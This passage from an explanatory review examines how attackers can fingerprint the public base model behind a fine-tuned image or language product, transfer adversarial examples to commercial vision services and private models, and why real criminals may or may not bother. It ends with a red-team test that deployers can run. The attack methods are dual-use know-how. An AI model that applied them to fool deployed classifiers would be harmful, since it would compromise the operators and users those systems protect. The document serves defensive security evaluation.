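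The identification test sent each private model 10 zero-feature images for each of seven candidates, or 70 queries in total, and measured how unevenly the model spread its scores across the classes. A result of 0 means all the scores are equal, and values near 1 mean a few classes dominate. The right candidate never scored above 0.058, and the wrong ones never scored below 0.443. The test could also tell apart two releases of Inception-v3 with the same architecture. However, it needs the model's full scores and works only if the developer trained just the last layer.

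*Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that identifies the base of a private model from its top labels alone. For each candidate base, the attacker pairs ordinary photographs with constructed images that can look like noise but produce nearly the same features in that base. If the private model uses that base with its weights frozen, it should usually give both images in a pair the same label, whereas a model with a different base should do so mostly by chance. The attacker picks the candidate whose pairs receive matching labels most often.

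The test identified the base of all 126 private models that the researchers built from seven candidates, using 50 image pairs per candidate, or 700 queries in total. On CIFAR-100 classifiers, 10 pairs per candidate were enough to identify the base more than 80% of the time. The test works better with more classes because two unrelated images are less likely to get the same label. For example, image pairs made for VGG19 got matching labels 66% to 86% of the time on cat-and-dog classifiers built on VGG16, but only 4% to 13% of the time on CIFAR-100 classifiers.

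The test also wrongly assigned a base to 5 of 18 models whose real base wasn't among the candidates, and to 5 of 36 models trained from scratch. It generally became less accurate as developers fine-tuned more of the backbone. When they discarded the last two blocks of the base and the attacker didn't know this, the test identified only 66% of the models.

Fine-tuning can therefore hide which base model a product was built on, as well as weaken the attack. But even a failed identification is useful to an attacker. Wang, Yao and colleagues point out that attackers can use the identification test to find the products that are easiest to fool and leave the rest alone.

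### Identifying the base of a language model

For language models, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare the next token (a word or part of a word) that two models predict after the same random prompts. The similarity between a candidate base f and a private model g is

μ = (number of prompts where f and g give the same token) / T

where T is the number of prompts. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the test measures how often g agrees with a set of control models as well. It names f as the base only if f agrees with g significantly more often than every other model does.

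The more prompts the test uses, the smaller the difference it can detect. Suppose a private model agrees with its base on 45% of prompts and with the closest control on 38%. With 100 prompts, the 7-point gap is about the size of its standard error and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 prompts, the gap is about three times its standard error. An attacker can reduce the number of queries needed by choosing prompts on which the candidate models tend to disagree.

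Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face. The test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so these rates may not hold for the largest ones. The researchers also assumed that developers weren't trying to hide the base. *Stemma* (2026) makes the same assumption. Its test needs only the private model's text replies and the candidate base's scores for each possible next token. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can compute those scores.

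Keeping the base model secret mostly delays attackers if the product answers public queries freely. Secrecy helps more if the product limits queries or never shows its output. Seven hundred attempts might go unnoticed on an image-tagging service but not at a bank's face check. Even an attacker who can't query the product has a good chance of guessing the base if most developers choose from a few popular ones, and can design one attack against several bases at once.

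### Getting the change to the model unnoticed

An attacker who uploads a file controls every byte of it, but one who stands in front of a camera doesn't control the lighting, angle or compression, any of which may disturb the perturbation. To attack a model that reads brain signals, an attacker would have to interfere with the recording equipment or the stored data.

Wang, Yao and colleagues deleted about 40% of each image's pixels at random before their face-recognition model classified it, repeated this three times and took the majority answer. The attack's success at producing a chosen identity fell from 92.6% to about 30%, while accuracy on ordinary faces fell from 98.6% to 91.4%. But attacks that aimed for any wrong identity still succeeded 92.5% of the time. An attacker who knows about the deletions can also include them when computing the attack. Noise in the images that reach the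 model therefore protects better against impersonation than against attacks meant only to make recognition fail.

How much an attacker can change an input without being noticed depends on who, if anyone, inspects it. A guard might stop a traveller wearing glasses with a strange pattern, but nobody may look at a photograph uploaded to an automated service. Nasr and colleagues argue that the number of altered bytes hardly matters for malware, because a file that still does its damage is useful to the attacker. An attacker can change every byte of a comment hidden in a web page's code without changing how the page looks. A deployer who tests only changes of up to 8 levels per pixel, the limit common in research, may underestimate what a real attacker can do.

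### Attacks on commercial image services

Adversarial examples can also transfer to models trained independently of the attacker's surrogate, and tests on commercial services give some idea of how much. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked image-recognition services from Google, Baidu, Amazon and Alibaba. They trained surrogates on about 5,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, some starting from ImageNet weights and some from random ones. They altered 200 photographs in 180 ways, by varying the surrogate and the attack method, and sent them to each service. None of the surrogates was known to share weights with a service's model.

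The services return several labels for each image, so the researchers counted a mistake when no sufficiently confident label matched the object. The table gives the average mistake rate over the attacks from ResNet surrogates, and the rate for an attack that uses random noise.

| Service | Average attack | Random noise selected on a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 39.1% |
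| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | 25.4% |

The researchers made the noise by randomly moving every pixel up or down by 0.1, or about 25 levels if pixels run from 0 to 1. They tried up to 1,000 patterns per image, stopping when one fooled the surrogate. This noise did better than many gradient-based attacks with the same per-pixel limit. The average in the table also includes attacks that search for very small changes, so it partly reflects smaller perturbations.

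The researchers found that error rates followed the perturbation's Euclidean size, which combines the changes to all pixels, much more closely than they followed the largest change to any one pixel. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore be due to the perturbation's size alone. The noise is also an imperfect control, because the researchers used the surrogate to help select it.

The service under attack accounted for about 65% of the variation in error rates, the attack method for another 24%, and the surrogate's pretraining and training data for only about 1%. Mao and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the services, because they tested few classes and matched the labels by hand. The companies have probably replaced these models since then. But an independently trained model clearly isn't safe just because the attacker doesn't have its base model. *Towards Understanding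 and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) reports attacks computed on a ResNet-50 that made Google's service label a hamster and an arctic fox as corn.

### Whether real attackers would bother

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that criminals have easier ways to fool a machine-learning system. In 2022 they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

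The researchers also examined phishing pages that a security company's detector could not classify with confidence. There were about 9,000 such pages in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In the rest, they found tricks that have been used for decades and no sign that attackers had computed gradients.

In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the attack with the fewest queries wasn't the quickest to make. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that an attacker's time often matters more than the number of queries, though few researchers measure that time.

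Real products also have other defences around the model. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, and the first ones blocked most bulk attempts before they reached a deep-learning model. Fooling that model wouldn't have been enough to get spam through.

Later work mostly agrees. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It lists reasons such cases may pose little risk, including that success wouldn't give a real attacker what they wanted, or that academics had staged the attack without malice. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there were still very few cases of real adversaries using gradients to cause harm. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection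 systems, but its evidence comes from Apruzzese and colleagues.

None of this work identifies a criminal who attacked a fine-tuned product through its public base. That is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because the search of the incident database covers only the years up to 2022 and a victim could easily mistake a successful attack for an ordinary error. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

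The Gmail case also shows when the economic argument fails. Disguising malware from an advanced scanner normally takes a lot of work, but with Magika's weights public, it was easier to change a few bytes so that the file went to the wrong scanner. Open weights make a gradient attack easier, so a deployer should compare the effort it takes with that of the attacker's next-best option. An attacker may have nothing to gain from either against a plant-identification app, but often does against a malware filter, an identity check or a content filter.

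### Many products, one base

A popular base also gives attackers more reason to develop an attack, because one attack may work on many products. Suppose an attack costs $1,000 to develop, works on 30% of the products built on a base, and earns $100 from each product it fools. The attacker would expect to earn only $30 if one product used the base, which wouldn't cover the development cost, but $3,000 if 100 products did. Each deployer's risk therefore depends partly on how many others choose the same base, which it can't control.

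Two collections that Nikolić and colleagues assembled from popular Hugging Face models give a rough idea of how concentrated these choices are. One has 10 pretrained models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters and about 100 models derived from them, or about 10 per base. The other has 57 smaller pretrained models and 383 derived ones, or about 7 per base. Both collections are only samples of the site, and neither includes private models.

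Wang, Yao and colleagues compare this lack of diversity to many programs relying on the same flawed software library. The comparison is useful but imperfect. A flawed library usually fails in the same way everywhere, whereas Ban and Dong found that a perturbation that fools one fine-tuned model may do little to another from the same base. A weak base is also harder to repair, because each developer who fine-tuned the old weights would have to fine-tune again from the new ones.

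Provenance tests can help an attacker choose a target, but they can also help a company find the products it needs to check. Nikolić and colleagues designed theirs partly so that an organisation that finds a problem in a base model can work out which of its own models inherited it.

### What the alternatives cost

Training from scratch removes the inherited weights, but many developers don't have enough data to do it. Wang, Yao and colleagues started from a public base model and built a face recogniser that was 93.5% accurate with only 10 photographs of each of 65 people. The same architecture trained from random weights did little better than guessing. Chin and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy is smaller with larger datasets but can still be serious.

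Developers who have the data may still be unable to afford training. Inception-v3, a small model by present standards, took two weeks to train on eight graphics processors. Nikolić and colleagues cite a report that Meta used two clusters of 24,000 processors each to train Llama 3. Few companies would spend that much to avoid a risk with no confirmed victims.

A developer could instead choose a base whose weights aren't public, but Wang, Yao and colleagues note that an attacker could pose as a customer to get access. That works if customers receive the weights, and is much harder if the provider keeps them on its own servers. A less popular open base would be harder for an attacker to guess, and fewer models would share its weaknesses, but it may also be less accurate or less well tested. Public weights also let outside researchers find a weakness before criminals do, as they did with Magika.

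Most developers, then, can realistically choose only which public base to use and how to adapt it. How much of the base they retrain can greatly affect the risk, and defensive fine-tuning against the base can reduce it further. Which of these measures are worthwhile depends on how vulnerable the particular product is, which the deployer can measure.

### A test that a deployer can run

A deployer can test this risk because it has everything an outside attacker has, as well as the finished product. The test requires a few hundred to a few thousand inputs that the product handles correctly, and no new research.

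1. **Attack the base.** Compute perturbations on the public weights, without using the private model. Include feature displacement at every layer and, if similar labelled data are easy to get, an attack through a surrogate fine-tuned from the base. Choose the settings on a different fine-tuned model, so that the test doesn't give the attacker knowledge they wouldn't have.
2. **Send the results through the real product.** Include any resizing, compression, recording and filtering that an attacker's input would go through. Try several perturbation budgets, up to the largest that would pass unnoticed in use.
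3. **Repeat with random noise.** Match both the largest change to any pixel and the Euclidean size, because Mao and colleagues found that the latter matters more. For max-norm attacks that change every pixel by the full budget, moving each pixel up or down at random by the same amount does both.
4. **Repeat with an unrelated surrogate.** It should match the base in architecture and accuracy as closely as possible but come from separate training. Two or three are better than one, since some surrogates are simply better for making attacks.
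5. **Attack the private model directly.** This white-box attack shows roughly how much worse things could get if the weights leaked.

Suppose a deployer does this with 1,000 images and gets the following error rates:

| Perturbation | Product's error |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 3% |
| Made on an unrelated surrogate | 18% |
| Made on the product's own base | 41% |
| Made on the product itself | 80% |

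The 15 points between noise and the unrelated surrogate are a risk the product would probably face with a different base too. The 23 points between the unrelated surrogate and the product's own base are the extra risk from building on these public weights. With 1,000 images, the margin of error on that gap is about 4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the unrelated surrogate had caused 38% error, the gap would be within the margin of error, and changing the base would probably achieve little.

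If noise does nearly as much damage as the attacks, the model is fragile in general, and training on noisy or compressed inputs is a sensible first step. If attacks do similar damage whichever surrogate they were made on, the product needs a defence against attacks from any source. If attacks made on the product's own base do much more damage than the others, the deployer has reason to retrain more of the backbone, train against attacks made on that base, or try another base and repeat the test.

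A low error rate shows only that these attacks failed, so the deployer should repeat the test when better attacks appear or the model changes. If the rate is high, the deployer has to work out how the errors affect the rest of the system. In Gmail, fooling Magika mattered because the file then reached the wrong scanner. The same error would have done much less harm if a second check had caught the file anyway.
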